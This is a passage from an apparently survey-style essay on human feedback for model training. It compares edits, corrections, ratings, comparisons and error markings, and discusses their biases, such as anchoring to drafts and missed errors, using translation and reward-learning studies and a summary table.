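*StalePO*, a paper from Amazon's translation services, aims to train a new translation model on editors' corrections of older drafts. On average, these corrections were closer to the drafts than to the new model's translations. More corrections of this kind would not have helped, because every editor had started from an older draft.

After the researchers trained the new model to imitate the corrections, its output matched other corrections of this kind more closely than the output of any other model they tested. Its BLEU score against those corrections rose by 8.4 points, but the share of its translations that passed seven automatic quality checks rose by only 1.8 points.

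Their own method lowers the probability of both the old draft and its correction, with a larger penalty for the draft, while a separate term keeps the model close to its earlier output. The model thus learns the direction of the edits without imitating the corrected text. The pass rate rose by 14.9 points, and by 13.8 when professional translators did the checking. Most of the gain was in style and fluency. Accuracy got slightly worse, by 5.4 points in the automatic checks and 3.5 in the human ones. The researchers had selected corrections that improved style and punctuation, so the result provides little evidence about whether the method could correct substantive errors.

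### Several kinds of feedback on the same task

The ideal experiment would collect ratings, comparisons, critiques and edits of the same outputs from comparable people, then train a model on each. The largest comparison of this kind, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), simulated six kinds of feedback rather than collecting them from people. It used ten environments, with tasks such as controlling a walking robot or driving on a motorway. Each kind of feedback could train a competitive agent in at least some environments. Feedback that described which situations and actions were good generally worked best.

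Jeon and colleagues define a correction as a change to behaviour that the person has observed, as does *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

In the simulation, however, this dependence hardly mattered. To produce a correction, Metz and colleagues ran an expert program from the same starting position and kept the result if it beat the original. The expert never had to start from the behaviour it was correcting, so λ was effectively 1. The errors they added later were random noise in the underlying reward and did not simulate anchoring to a draft. The experiment therefore shows what a model could learn from corrections if people gave them without anchoring. Metz and colleagues call for human studies of the biases in each kind of feedback.

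Kreutzer and colleagues' marking study did use real feedback. They measured the trained translation systems by their edit rate against independent human translations, so lower is better:

| Training | Edit rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 58.6 |
| All corrections | 57.4 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 57.9 |
| All markings | 57.4 |
| Random markings | 58.1 |

A fifth of the corrections took about as much work as all the markings, so markings gave more improvement for the effort. Reducing each correction to one number, the share of words the editor had changed, also gave 57.4. Random markings achieved over 40% of the improvement, so much of the gain must have come from training on this kind of text. The test was probably too coarse to detect what the editors' wording added or what harm their mistakes did. Human judges also found little difference, rating 65% of the translations at least as good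 as the original system's after training on corrections and 64% after training on markings.

More recent work suggests that feedback can be good for repairing an output without producing good training data. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) trained two models on websites revised in response to different kinds of feedback. Critiques based on reading the code had worked well for fixing individual sites, but models trained on the resulting revisions were rated lowest (982 and 974, on a scale like the one used in chess). Models trained on revisions based on feedback from people who had used the sites were rated highest (1014 and 1023). The margins of error overlap, so this ranking is tentative.

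Comparisons and written feedback can also favor different responses. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) describes an experiment in which models improved a response either with or without a user's complaint about it. Versions written without the complaint fixed the problem less often, but in most settings a language model judge preferred them to the versions written with it. People might choose differently. Still, a complaint such as "the sales figure is wrong" gives the developer information that a general preference between two summaries may not reveal.

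### Which biases are specific to edits?

People miss substantive errors when they rate outputs as well as when they edit them. Crowdworkers overlooked factual errors when they only had to tick a box, and reviewers rated ChatGPT's answers "flawless" even though the answers had flaws.

Anchoring can affect ratings too. According to *Bridging the Gap*, people who judge a text on its own may fail to think of better alternatives and so rate it too highly. Someone else's verdict can also sway a rater. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) showed raters errors that a program had already marked, then asked them to finish the marking and give a score. This cut the time per marked error from 71 to 31 seconds with no loss of quality, and the raters showed little tendency to accept the program's marks blindly. The program was set to mark too much rather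 than too little, which may have helped, since rejecting a false alarm is easier than noticing an unmarked error.

Missed errors have different consequences in corrections than in ratings and comparisons. Suppose raters who miss the false sales figure give the smooth summary a 4, those who notice it give the summary a 2, and everyone gives a clumsy but accurate summary a 3. If 30% notice, the false summary averages 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.4 and beats the accurate one. However many raters there are, it will keep winning unless at least half of them notice the error. Comparisons have the same problem, because the 70% who miss the error choose the smoother text.

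If the same people edit the false summary instead, a model trained to imitate their texts learns to write the error that 70% of them left in. Ratings can't cause this because they contain no text to imitate. But when the edits are used as preferences, the only direct signal about the figure comes from the 30% who fixed it. In this example, the model then learns the right lesson about sales, whereas it would learn the wrong one from ratings or comparisons of whole summaries. For a missed error, edits are therefore worse feedback than ratings or comparisons if the model imitates them, but better if they are used as preferences.

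Text that editors keep can also teach a model to copy its input. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang and colleagues trained a model to edit responses by imitating human edits, and found that it could return a response unchanged. They suspect the model learned to copy as a shortcut, because human edits keep most of the opening words, so copying gets those words right. To address this, they trained the model to prefer good edits to unchanged responses.

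Overcorrection and private knowledge are also problems only when people write the feedback. A rater can misjudge a good summary but can't damage it or add facts that only the rater knows.

| Form of feedback | Main bias | Cause | Does averaging help? | Effect in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar rating | Leniency, use of only part of the scale | Personal standards | Yes, and so does standardising each rater's scores | The model may learn which outputs went to lenient raters |
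| Rating or comparison | Credit for confident, polished text | Facts take effort to check | No, if most raters share the bias | The model may become more assertive without becoming more accurate |
| Comparison | Unstable choices between similar outputs | Small differences, changing standards | Yes, for random disagreement | A noisy signal, with no sign of whether both outputs are bad |
| Error marking | Silence about missing words and word order | Annotators can highlight only what is there | No | No signal to add what is missing |
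| Critique | Faults left unmentioned | Critics notice or report only some of them | More critics help if they work independently | The revised text keeps the other faults |
| Edit: text the editor kept | Anchoring, missed errors | The editor starts from the draft | Not with one draft; different drafts remove only what they don't share | Imitation repeats the errors; preference training gives little direct signal about them |
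| Edit: text the editor changed | Stylistic imprint, overcorrection, private knowledge | The editor is free to rewrite | Yes, for personal taste, if several people edit each draft | The model may learn taste as if it were quality, or invent details |
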